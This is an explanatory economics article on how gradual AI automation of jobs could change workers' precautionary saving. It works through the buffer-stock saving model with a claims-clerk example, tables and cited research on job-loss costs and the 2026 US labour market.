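# Precautionary Saving and Income Risk During Gradual AI Automation

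## What precautionary saving is and why gradual automation raises the question

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because they are unsure what they will earn. Economists usually study it in connection with unemployment, illness or unsteady pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds another source of uncertainty about earnings, because it may take over much of the work in some occupations over several years, and nobody can tell a given worker how much her job will change, or when.

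Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company still earns her full pay of $60,000 a year. Software now drafts some of the letters she used to write, and she thinks AI may do most of her work in the coming years. If it does, she expects to end up in a job that pays half as much. Her payslips show no loss of income yet, but she may start spending less this month.

### Two reasons to save

She saves partly because she expects her income to be lower on average than she used to think. She would do this expected-loss saving even if she knew the exact date and size of the cut, much as people save for retirement. She also saves because she does not know which future she will get and wants a reserve in case it is the bad one. Precautionary saving is the extra saving this uncertainty causes, beyond what the lower average calls for. Carroll and Kimball (2006) make the same distinction in *Precautionary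 Saving and Precautionary Wealth* by comparing a person whose future income is risky with one who is certain to receive the average.

A small calculation separates the two amounts. Suppose the clerk earns $60,000 a year in the first half of her remaining working life and either $60,000 or $30,000 a year in the second. She gets no interest on savings, cares equally about both halves, and is hurt equally by a given percentage cut in spending at any standard of living. How much she should save then depends on how likely she thinks the pay cut is.

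| Chance of the pay cut | Expected-loss saving per year | Precautionary saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,500 | $1,140 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $2,060 |
| 90% | $13,500 | $570 |
| 100% | $15,000 | $0 |

The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions, and two periods are a crude picture of a career, but the pattern is more general. When the clerk thinks a pay cut is possible but unlikely, precaution accounts for over two-fifths of her saving. As the cut becomes more likely, her total saving rises but precaution makes up a shrinking share of it. In dollars, precautionary saving first grows, then shrinks, and falls to zero once she is sure of the loss. Survey evidence that frightened workers save more is therefore not enough to show precautionary saving, because they may be saving for a loss they expect.

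The precautionary column also depends on her prudence, which is economists' term for the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier around the same average. A person can dislike risk without being prudent. In *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, Ventura and Horioka (2025) give the example of such a consumer, who has 20 units of income now and an even chance of 20 or nothing later. The best plan is to save 5, the same as if a later income of 10 were certain. Ventura and Horioka call this kind of saving "intertemporal precautionary saving" and reserve "pure precautionary saving" for the effect of risk alone. Their example matters here because job loss has no matching upside, so a higher risk of it almost always both lowers expected income and makes income more uncertain.

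Economists drew this distinction before they had these names for it. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes listed eight motives for saving, beginning with Precaution, a reserve against unforeseen contingencies. He separated it from Foresight, which covers an anticipated change in the relation between a family's income and its needs. Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) began the standard formal analysis. As Ventura and Horioka recount, Leland showed that risk aversion alone does not make people save more when income varies more around a given average. The value of an extra dollar must also rise at an increasing rate as spending falls, a condition Miles Kimball named prudence in 1990. Sandmo's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (1970) examined Kenneth Boulding's conjecture that workers in insecure jobs save more than otherwise similar workers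 in secure ones. Sandmo widened the range of future income while keeping its average the same, so that an even chance of 10 or 20 became an even chance of 9 or 21. He proved that saving rises if people become more willing to gamble with future spending when they expect more of it and have less to spend today. He also showed that the result does not carry over to risk on the savings themselves, since a person who saves more then has more to lose. A clerk whose pension fund holds technology shares faces risk to both income and savings.

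### Planning over a lifetime

The idea of expected-loss saving comes from models in which households plan ahead. In the life-cycle hypothesis, which Modigliani reviewed in his 1985 Nobel lecture, *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, people save during their earning years and spend the money in old age. The permanent-income hypothesis puts more weight on unpredictable changes from year to year. In *The Implications of the Pure Theory of Consumer Behavior*, Friedman (1957) reasoned that a household that knows its income is unusually high, and expects less later, will base its spending on its normal income. The clerk's salary is now unusually high in this sense, although it has not changed.

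Campbell (1986), in *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, turned the reasoning into an equation in which saving equals the present value of the declines in labour income that people expect. In American data for 1953 to 1984, he found that total saving helped to predict changes in labour income. Saving rose and fell much like a statistical forecast of income declines, though their average levels were far apart. The equation leaves out precaution. The usual justification for the equation assumes preferences without prudence, which Wang, in *Caballero Meets Bewley* (2003), considers implausible. Friedman himself noted that uncertainty gives people an additional reason to save.

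Savings protect a household much better against a temporary loss of income than a permanent one. If the clerk has twenty working years left, a year without pay followed by a return to her old salary is a temporary shock. It costs her $60,000, or $3,000 a year when spread over those twenty years. A permanent shock lasts for the rest of working life, and a halving of her pay would cost her $30,000 in every one of the twenty years. The easily spent wealth that a household keeps against bad years is its buffer stock. Deaton (1989), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, found that for impatient people who cannot borrow, a buffer protects spending less well, and at a higher cost, the more persistent the swings in income are. People may still hold a bigger buffer when swings are more persistent. Aiyagari (1994), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, calculated that uninsured earnings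 risk adds only modestly to a country's saving rate at plausible levels of risk, but could add 7 to 14 percentage points if earnings were variable and persistent enough. Whether automation would push earnings risk into that range is an open question, and much of the economic effect depends on it.

### Risks that insurance and averages do not remove

The clerk can insure her house against fire, but no company will sell her a policy that pays out if her occupation loses half its value. Public unemployment insurance typically replaces part of a wage for a limited time. Economists call markets incomplete when people cannot buy insurance against losing earnings. In Ventura and Horioka's example of the opposite case, a person expects a later income of 4, plus or minus some amount, and can trade suitable financial claims with a partner who does not mind risk. After trading, she has exactly 4 to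 spend whichever way things turn out. Without such trades she has to rely on her own savings, which work less well because she gives up spending in the good future as well as in the bad one.

Insurance is easiest to organise for individual income risk, which is uncertainty about one household's income that averages out across the population but not for the household itself. The main example in Friedman's *The Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1957) is illness, which hardly changes a group's average income because some people fall ill and others do not. Bad weather that hits all the farmers in a district does not average out, and neither does a sudden shift in demand for the product that a whole group of workers makes. Automation can create both kinds of risk. AI may eliminate one clerk's job but not a colleague's, or it may lower pay for office work in general.

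The two forms of saving affect the economy as a whole differently. Keynes thought that changes in people's expectations about their own future income would probably "average out for the community as a whole", although he allowed that extreme uncertainty about the future could affect spending sharply. In Wang's model, they average out exactly. Total labour income is constant, so people having a lucky year save as much as unlucky people draw down, and expected-loss saving sums to zero. Precautionary saving does not cancel, because everyone faces risk and wants a reserve. Widespread automation would break the assumption that total labour income is constant. If millions of clerks expect the same fall in pay, no equal group of workers expects a matching rise, so their expected-loss saving adds up too. It could still cancel in part if the owners of firms that gain from AI begin to spend their expected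 profits.

### What makes automation gradual

Automation is gradual when it takes years for AI systems to become more capable, for employers to put them to use, and for jobs and pay to change as a result. These developments can move at different speeds. A system that can settle a simple insurance claim may exist long before an insurer trusts it, connects it to its records and rewrites its procedures. The insurer may then shrink the department slowly by not replacing people who retire. Displacement, the loss of a job or of paid tasks because a machine or program now does the work, comes at the end of this process. Researchers can measure AI exposure much earlier. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for, and an exposed occupation may lose no jobs.

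The clerk reads the news, tries the software and talks to colleagues, so she can start to fear displacement years before any happens. This interval gives her time to save. If AI took her job overnight, she could draw only on what she had already saved. The interval also lets her retrain, change occupation or work extra hours. Carroll and Kimball point out that people can build a reserve by working more as well as by spending less, and that most research on the subject leaves out the extra work.

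*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief by Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler, analyses two waves of a national US survey of household heads. In December 2025, about 10% of respondents feared losing their own job to AI, and six in ten expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. These expectations may prove wrong, but people base their saving decisions on what they expect.

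A gradual rise in risk may also change when households save. Carroll and Kimball distinguish precautionary saving, which is a flow, from precautionary wealth, the stock it builds. In the buffer-stock model, an impatient household moves towards a target ratio of wealth to normal income and stops building its reserve once it gets there. A single jump in risk should therefore produce a burst of saving that fades. If the risk from AI seems to grow each year, the target keeps rising, and the extra saving could last as long as the perceived risk keeps growing.

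### From household worry to spending, interest rates and politics

The economic argument about automation and saving has several steps, each plausible but not certain to hold. Riskier earnings lead households to save more, which reduces total spending. Weaker spending and a larger supply of savings lower interest rates. Insecurity, along with any effects it has on jobs and asset prices, changes what voters want from government.

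Households may be unable or unwilling to save more. In the Boston Fed results, workers who feared losing their job to AI were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjustment for income, age and other differences. They may already have been short of money, or have expected to lose their job so soon that they would spend the year living on savings. Many people also keep little or no buffer. Economists call a household hand-to-mouth if it spends its income as it arrives, and Campbell and Mankiw argued in 1989 that American data looked as if about half of consumers did so. Economists also disagree about how strong the precautionary motive is among those who save. Carroll and Kimball cite studies that attribute only a few percent of household wealth to it in Italy and between 20% and 50% in the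 United States, a gap they think is too wide to reflect real differences in behaviour.

Total spending need not fall when some households cut back, because others may spend more or firms may invest more. The outcome depends partly on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a given period. Carroll and Kimball explain why this share is higher for people with little wealth. An extra dollar adds to their means and also eases their fear of a bad year, a fear that rich households have little of. Automation that moves income from clerks to shareholders could therefore lower spending even if nobody saved more as a precaution, so studies have to separate this effect from that of precautionary saving.

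If total spending does come under pressure, the outcome depends on the natural rate of interest, also known as the neutral rate or r-star. This is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. A greater wish to save lowers it. If the central bank can lower actual rates as far, cheaper borrowing encourages investment to fill the gap. If it cannot, incomes fall instead. Keynes argued that thrift determines how fast a country accumulates capital only when the interest rate keeps everyone employed, and that otherwise trying harder to save lowers income. Wang's model shows how much of the adjustment can come through the interest rate. Every loan in the model needs a borrower, so people cannot all add to their savings at once, and the rate drops until impatience to spend exactly offsets the precautionary motive. In reality, AI may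 also push the natural rate up by leading firms to borrow more to build data centres and buy equipment.

A political response does not require any of the earlier steps. A clerk may vote for better unemployment insurance, taxes on the firms that gain, or limits on the pace of automation because she could not build up savings of her own. Government policy also affects saving. A promise of generous support for displaced workers removes part of their reason to save, so how much workers save as a precaution depends on what they believe the state will do for them.

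## How the buffer-stock model of saving works

Splitting the clerk's career into two halves separated precaution from saving for an expected loss, but it didn't show how large a reserve she would aim for, how quickly she would build it, or when she would stop. The buffer-stock model covers these points by repeating one decision, how much to spend this year, over a whole working life. That decision is easiest to follow with only two periods.

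### Spending now and spending later

Call spending now c₁ and spending later c₂. A function u(c) records how well off a person is when she spends c. Its slope u′(c), her marginal utility, is what one more dollar is worth to her at that level. The slope falls as spending rises, because a dollar matters less to someone who is already comfortable. A person who cannot improve on her plan satisfies

u′(c₁) = β(1+r)E[u′(c₂)],

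which economists call the Euler condition. Here r is the real interest rate, β is the weight she gives to later well-being (1 for equal weight, less if she is impatient), and E takes the average over the futures she might face. The left side is what she loses by saving another dollar. The right side is what she gains, since the dollar grows to 1+r and she values it, on average, at E[u′(c₂)]. Whenever the right side is larger she should save more, and each dollar she moves narrows the gap.

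Uncertainty affects saving through that average. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c. Someone certain to spend 90 later values an extra later dollar at 1/90, or 0.0111. Someone who will spend 100 with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2 also spends 90 on average, but values the extra dollar at 0.8/100 + 0.2/50, or 0.0120, which is 8% more. The curve 1/c is steep at low spending and flat at high spending, so a drop to 50 raises the value of a dollar far more than a rise to 100 lowers it. Such a curve is convex, meaning that the third derivative of utility, u‴, is positive. Because of this convexity, risk alone raises the right side of the Euler condition, and a person has to save more to restore the balance.

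Suppose she earns 100 now and will later earn either 100, with probability 0.8, or 50, with probability 0.2. She gets no interest and cares equally about both periods. If she were sure of the average, 90, she would save 5 and spend 95 in each period. With the risk, her saving s has to satisfy

1/(100−s) = 0.8/(100+s) + 0.2/(50+s).

At s = 5 the left side is 0.0105 and the right side is 0.0113, so saving 5 is too little. The two sides are equal at about s = 7.9. She saves 5 of this because her average income will be lower and about 2.9 because of the risk. Her savings protect her only modestly, since she will still spend 107.9 if things go well and only 57.9 if they go badly.

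Miles Kimball, in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990), measured the strength of the precautionary motive by prudence, −u‴/u″. This is the standard measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, taken one derivative further. Multiplying prudence by c gives relative prudence. Most of the literature uses constant relative risk aversion, under which a person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of her spending equally whether she is rich or poor. Marginal utility is then c⁻ᵞ, where γ measures risk aversion. Differentiating gives u″ = −γc⁻ᵞ⁻¹ and u‴ = γ(γ+1)c⁻ᵞ⁻², so relative prudence is γ+1. Log utility has γ = 1 and relative prudence of 2. Carroll (2001) notes in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* that a person with γ = 2 would be indifferent between $66,666 for certain and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. Raising γ from 1 to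 3 in the saving example lifts the precautionary part of saving from 2.9 to 6.4 and leaves the other part at 5.

Kimball also showed that a small risk affects saving in about the same way as a certain loss equal to half of absolute prudence times the variance of income. This approximation gives about 2.1 of precautionary saving in the example, but the exact figure is 2.9. Variance understates the precautionary motive when the bad outcome is unlikely but severe. An even chance of earning 110 or 70 has the same average and variance as the original gamble but adds only 2.1 to saving.

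In this model, γ sets both how much a person dislikes risk and how willing they are to move spending between periods, though these are different traits. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* separates the two and shows that if absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer, the precautionary motive is stronger than risk aversion, however willing they are to move spending over time.

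A more basic objection is that the precautionary motive depends on the shape economists assume for utility. If utility is quadratic, marginal utility is a straight line, u‴ is zero, and the person in the example saves exactly 5 whatever the risk. Economists relied on this case for years because they could solve it. Carroll replies that quadratic utility has absurd implications. People become more averse to a given gamble as they grow richer, and beyond a "bliss point" extra spending makes them worse off.

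### From two periods to a working life

With many periods, the Euler condition must hold between each year and the next, and it is hard to find a spending rule that satisfies it every time. Caballero (1990), in *Consumption Puzzles and Precautionary Savings*, derived an exact formula by assuming exponential utility. In it, a person spends the steady income that her wealth and expected earnings could support, minus a fixed amount for precaution. This amount depends heavily on how long income shocks last. Suppose earnings vary by 10% a year, the interest rate is 4% and relative risk aversion averages 1. Based on Caballero's figures, precaution lowers spending by about 0.35% if each shock fades by a fifth a year, about 2.5% if it fades by a twentieth a year, and 12.5% if it never fades.

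In the same paper, Caballero compared a one-in-ten chance of a large loss, which resembles the risk of job loss, with a one-in-ten chance of a large gain. The two gambles had the same average and variance, but the first produced nearly four times as much precautionary saving when risk aversion was high and about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much when it was low.

Exponential utility has faults, which Caballero acknowledged. It allows spending below zero, and it makes precautionary saving the same at every level of wealth. Constant relative risk aversion avoids both problems, but it gives no exact formula for spending once earnings are risky. In *Optimal Consumption with Stochastic Income* (1989), Zeldes approximated the spending rule numerically and found that it often differs dramatically from the one quadratic utility gives. Deaton added impatience and a ban on borrowing. In Carroll's *Buffer-Stock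 Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), buffer-stock behaviour emerges when households face important income uncertainty and are impatient enough.

Carroll's version starts from American survey data on family incomes. Each household has a normal level of earnings that grows by about 3% a year in the prime working years, with lasting ups and downs of about 10%. Its earnings also vary temporarily around that level by a similar amount. In one year out of 200, the household earns essentially nothing because of unemployment, illness or disability. Its cash on hand in any year is that year's earnings plus whatever it saved earlier.

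The computer finds the spending rule by working backwards. In the last year of life the household spends everything. For the year before, the program tries different amounts of spending at each possible level of cash on hand and keeps the one that gives the best combination of present and expected future well-being. It then moves back another year, taking the rule it just found as given. Dividing everything by normal earnings simplifies the calculation, because one rule then applies to both high and low earners. After about ten rounds the rule hardly changes, so a worker aged 30 and one aged 40 with the same ratio of cash to earnings spend nearly the same share.

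Few people could do this calculation, and economists could not do it either until computers became fast enough. Friedman defended such models by arguing that an expert billiard player does not need physics to know where the balls will go. Carroll and Todd Allen tested this defence by simulating people who learn to save by trial and error, and the simulated people needed about a million years of model time to find a reasonably good rule. Learning from other people should be faster, but Carroll saw no reason to expect good choices soon after something new, such as credit cards, enters people's lives. The same concern applies to AI. A simple habit such as keeping a few months' pay in the bank would still match the model quite well while risks stay the same, but it would be a worse guide to how many more months' pay a worker should add when the risk changes.

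Nobody in the model borrows, even though lenders would let them, because they might have a year with no income. Someone who reached such a year in debt would have nothing to live on. If the worst possible year instead paid half of normal income, people would borrow up to what they could certainly repay. Carroll found that this self-restraint affects behaviour in almost the same way as a lender's limit. When lenders allow debts of up to 30% of a year's income, households hold less wealth, by about 30% of a year's income, and react to an extra dollar as before. Similarly, a study of American credit cards by David Gross and Nicholas Souleles found that when card companies raised credit limits, debts rose until people had about as much unused credit as before.

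### Why wealth settles at a target

Two motives affect the household's wealth. One is impatience, which makes it want to spend more than it earns. This happens when (Rβ)^(1/γ) is smaller than G, where R is 1+r and G is the growth factor of income. The left side is the growth factor of spending if there were no risk. With 4% interest, β of 0.96 and γ of 2, it equals 0.9992, so the household would like to keep its spending nearly flat while its income grows by 3% a year. To do that, it would have to spend some of its future income now.

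Prudence works in the other direction, and it weakens as wealth rises. A household with two weeks' income in the bank worries far more about a bad year than one with three years' income. When wealth is high, impatience outweighs prudence and the household runs its savings down. As they shrink, the fear of a bad year grows until it is just strong enough to stop the decline. The ratio of wealth to normal income at which this happens is the target. If an unlucky year takes the household below its target, prudence outweighs impatience and the household rebuilds its savings. In Carroll's simulations the average household holds about five months' income.

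Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, prove when a target ratio of wealth to income exists. A whole population can have a stable ratio even if some individuals have no target. When a person's normal income falls permanently, her ratio jumps, but she accounts for a smaller share of total income, so the average does not grow without limit.

The target depends on expected income growth as well as risk. When Carroll lowered growth in the model from 3% a year to 2%, average wealth rose from 0.43 to 0.52 years' income. With no growth, it rose to 2.26 years, because the household no longer had future raises to borrow against and was barely impatient. A worker who expects AI to end her pay rises could therefore want a much larger reserve even if her income became no less predictable. However, fast-growing countries tend to save more. There is no agreed explanation,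 although Carroll and co-authors have suggested that people are slow to change their spending habits.

News about distant income should have little effect on an impatient household's spending. Carroll simulated households that learn their income will grow by 2% a year from now on instead of 3%. They cut spending as if they discounted future income at 39% a year, because they had never counted on that income. At that rate, a dollar lost ten years from now is worth about four cents today, compared with 68 cents at an interest rate of 4%. The 39% figure depends considerably on when the change happens and how much wealth households have. Still, it suggests that a buffer-stock saver would respond much more to a threat to income in the next year or two than to the prospect of automation in the 2030s.

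The model's main limitation is that it assumes households are impatient, and not all of them are. In the 1995 Survey of Consumer Finances, American households aged 25 to 50 held a median of 0.29 years' income outside their homes and cars, which the model can match. The average was 1.02 years, because some held far more. Carroll concluded that the model needs patient households too, and that even with them it cannot match the wealth of the richest few per cent unless they want to leave bequests. From about age 50, or as early as 40 to 45 by another estimate, retirement becomes the main reason to save. Fear of losing pay becomes a weaker reason to save as wealth grows, since the very rich would finance almost none of their future spending from wages, so other motives may matter more for them. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) models people whose tolerance of risk changes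 over time, which gives them a reason to save that persists however wealthy they are.

### Why an extra dollar matters most to households with little

Spending rises steeply with cash on hand at first and then more slowly, a relationship economists call concave. The slope of this curve is the marginal propensity to consume, which is high for households with little in reserve because an extra dollar also eases their fear of a bad year. As wealth grows, the slope approaches the value it would have without risk, about 0.04 under Carroll's assumptions. The average household in Carroll's baseline, which has five months of savings, spends 33 cents of an extra dollar. Patient households, in the case with no income growth, spend only 6 cents.

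Buffer-stock theory can explain why spending rises and falls with predictable changes in income without assuming that people spend each pay cheque by rule of thumb or cannot borrow. In Carroll's simulations, households that plan perfectly well behave this way if they are impatient and face risk, and their average spending grows exactly as fast as their income. Spending data therefore cannot easily distinguish households that plan from those that never do, though the two groups would react differently to news of a coming risk.

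People whose wealth is hard to spend may behave as if they had little of it. A clerk with $200,000 of equity in her house and $1,500 in the bank may react to an extra dollar like someone with almost nothing. *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data* (2026) shows that the buffer-stock rule still holds in a model with both easily spent and hard-to-spend wealth, as long as the household leaves its house or pension alone. Spending then depends on cash on hand relative to normal income and on any temporary shocks still affecting earnings. The rule is less reliable after a large and lasting loss of pay, because people may then decide to sell the house or pay the penalty for withdrawing early from a pension. Workers who see automation coming have time to sell or withdraw on better terms.

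Households with little wealth do not necessarily cut spending most when risk rises, because they may have little left to cut. Carroll and Shanker point to work by Dirk Krueger, Kurt Mitman and Fabrizio Perri on the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, when middle-class Americans cut their spending more than the poor or the rich did.

### What happens when risk rises once

Carroll's second 2001 paper, *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*, simulates households with different chances of a year with no income. Carroll raises pay in ordinary years to compensate, so average income is the same in every row below and all the extra wealth is precautionary. The middle row shows more wealth than the five months above because these households (γ is 3) are somewhat more risk-averse than those in the earlier simulations.

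| Yearly chance of no income | Average wealth, in years of income | Share of a temporary extra dollar spent within the year | Share of a lasting change in income that reaches spending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

If the chance rises overnight from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 and stays there, the average household wants 1.39 years' income in reserve but has 0.62, a gap of 0.77. Based on the table, households near their target close roughly 16% of such a gap each year. They would therefore save about an extra 12% of a year's income in the first year and spend that much less. The extra saving shrinks as the gap closes, falling by half after four years and to less than a fifth of its initial level after ten. Spending recovers along the way and ends slightly higher than it began, because a larger reserve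 earns more interest. This rough estimate probably understates the first year's cut in spending, since households far below their target close the gap faster than those near it.

A slow rise in risk spreads the extra saving over time. If the target rose by the same total in ten equal yearly steps, and each step took people by surprise, extra saving would build up to about 6% of income by the tenth year and then fade. People who expected the later steps would start saving for them sooner. *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Toche, 2009) reduces the model to a formula for the target and a diagram of the path towards it, so that economists can trace such changes without heavy computation. *Dissecting Saving Dynamics* (Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer, 2019) applies the idea to the United States by letting the target depend on how much unemployment people expect and how easily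 they can borrow.

Direct tests on households give mixed results. In 2002 and 2004 an Italian survey asked people how much wealth they wanted to hold against emergencies, which is close to asking for their target wealth. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007) used the answers to test the model's prediction that people save more when below target and spend more when above it, and did not find that pattern. Later work by Jappelli and Pistaferri is more favorable to the model. *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (2025), a laboratory test of the model, cites their finding that when a household's normal income changes, its target wealth changes about one for one.

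### Temporary losses and lasting ones

With the average reserve of 0.62 years' income, the clerk earning $60,000 has about $37,000. That would replace more than half of her pay if she went a year without work and then returned to her old salary. If AI permanently halved her pay, the same $37,000 would cover the lost pay for only about fifteen months.

Deaton had already shown that in the extreme case where every shock to income is permanent, an impatient person who cannot borrow and has no savings never builds any. Her spending changes by the full amount of each change in income, because saving would only delay an adjustment she has to make anyway. Carroll added temporary shocks, which give people a reason to hold a reserve, and found that under most plausible assumptions, between 75% and 92% of a permanent change in income reaches spending at once and the rest follows later. Part of the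 delay arises because people set their savings target relative to their income. When the clerk's pay halves, her $37,000 goes from 0.62 years' income to 1.24 years' income, far more than she now needs, and she can spend some of it while she adjusts to the lower salary.

People in the model hold more wealth when permanent shocks are larger. When Carroll raised the typical permanent shock from 5% of income to 12%, average wealth rose from 0.50 to 0.83 years' income. But the larger reserve barely protected spending, because about 79% of a permanent change in income reached spending in both cases.

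Real households seem somewhat better protected than that. *Income Shocks and their Transmission into Consumption* (2024) reports Richard Blundell, Luigi Pistaferri and Ian Preston's estimates that a 10% permanent cut in income lowers spending by 6.4%, while temporary changes have almost no effect. Help from relatives, taxes and benefits could account for the difference. Or households may have seen some of the cuts coming and already reduced their spending, in which case the estimates understate the full effect. In data from after 1999, only 13% of a typical permanent change reaches spending, but households are much less protected against large or bad changes. *Consumption Partial Insurance in the Presence of Tail Income Risk* (2023) finds that bad permanent shocks tend to be larger than good ones, and that a larger share of each bad one reaches spending.

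## How gradual AI automation changes a worker's income risk

A buffer-stock household's saving depends on how likely a bad outcome is, how bad it would be and how long it would last. AI can change each of these separately, and some of the changes reduce saving. The risk for the claims clerk who earns $60,000 has five parts.

| Part of the risk | What it means for the clerk | Effect on her saving |
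|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Her expected pay falls | She saves more, even if she knows the exact amount. An expected raise has the opposite effect |
| Spread | Her pay could end up well above or well below the average | She saves more if she is prudent |
| Persistence | A loss could last for months or for the rest of her career | She wants a larger reserve, though it replaces less of a lasting loss |
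| Timing | The loss could be months or many years away | A nearer loss calls for faster saving but leaves less time. Once her pay stops, she draws on her savings |
| Shared losses | Many other workers lose pay at the same time | She saves more, because new jobs are scarcer and relatives can help less |

### Raises, cuts and when they come

The earlier example of a career in two halves can show the effect of a spread in possible pay on its own. Suppose that in the second half there is a one-in-four chance that AI halves the clerk's pay, a one-in-four chance that she ends up supervising the software for $90,000, and otherwise she stays at $60,000. Her average pay is still $60,000, so she has no expected loss to save for, but she saves about $3,950 a year, all of it as a precaution.

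If AI can only raise her income, she saves less. With an even chance of a raise to $80,000 and no chance of a cut, she will spend about $4,250 a year more than she earns, by borrowing or drawing on savings. If she were sure of the average, $70,000, she would overspend by $5,000, so precaution reduces her overspending by only $750. A household that refuses to borrow can overspend only by drawing on its existing savings.

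Workers who expect AI to raise their pay may be wrong about who will benefit. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compares the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that save labour from those that make workers more productive. Labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. Productivity-raising technologies were associated with higher employment and total pay in an occupation, but older and highly paid workers already in it tended to lose. A clerk could therefore earn less even if AI helps her occupation, as she expected. Early evidence from freelancing also shows both gains and losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and other work in which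 demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

The timing of a pay cut affects saving even when its size is certain. Suppose the clerk has twenty working years left, earns no interest, wants to spend the same amount every year and knows her pay will halve. If the cut is ten years away, she saves $15,000 a year and builds a reserve of $150,000. If it is one year away, she has to save $28,500 that year, and her reserve is about a fifth as large. A real household would probably save much less for the distant cut, since the impatient households in Carroll's simulations gave little weight to income ten years away.

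When job loss is very near, people may draw on savings before they can add to them. If the clerk earns $60,000 a year, loses her job in three months and then spends nine months on benefits worth half her pay, her income for the year is $37,500. If she still spends $50,000, she draws down her savings by $12,500, however worried she is. Being certain of the job loss also lowers saving, because it removes the precautionary reason to save.

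Some employers announce job cuts years in advance. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to the *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of announced job cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026). Workers there know roughly how many jobs will go but not whose, so they have a reason to save as a precaution and several years to do it.

### What losing a job has cost in the past

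The best evidence on the size and persistence of the losses comes from before generative AI. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years with the same employer. Over the next twenty years, they lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. In an average year, job loss reduced the value of a man's future earnings by 12%.

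On these estimates, the clerk would lose $84,000 in a good labour market and $168,000 in a bad one. A reserve of five months' pay, $25,000, would cover 30% of the smaller loss and 15% of the larger. Both losses are far smaller than the cost of a permanent halving of her pay, which would be several years' income. Davis and von Wachter deliberately chose job losses that tend to be costly, and they note that many others, perhaps most, cause little hardship. But the standard models of unemployment they tested produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones, so an economist who relies on such a model will underestimate what workers stand to lose.

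Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers in each occupation added computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with what displaced workers earned afterwards. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most. In their plain-language summary, they explain that these workers tend to lack the skills their old occupation now demands, so they move to one that still values their skills but pays less. If AI changes job requirements in a similar way, workers' losses will be long-lasting, and savings do little to protect against such losses.

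Losses could also bunch together in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a forecast by Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs, who finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If that happens again, AI would take jobs when losing one has historically cost workers about twice as much. At the average odds of one in 11 and with historical losses, the clerk's expected loss is about $7,600 if the layoffs come in good times and $15,300 if they come in a slump. Even the larger sum is only about 1.3% of her pay over twenty working years, so her main reason to save is the small chance of losing $168,000, rather than the expected loss.

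In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, US Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) raised the possibility of AI eliminating jobs before new ones appear, which would increase unemployment during the transition.

### What the 2026 labour market shows

American employers are hiring little and laying off few people. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, less than prices did. Job growth averaged 71,000 a month in 2026, a weak rate by recent standards. But economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that 47,000 a month, the average for the latest three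 months, is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last one more year. In such a market, a worker is less likely to lose her job but loses more if she does. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers now need about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and older fare worst. Five weeks' pay is about $5,800 for the clerk, so the longer search alone could justify a larger reserve.

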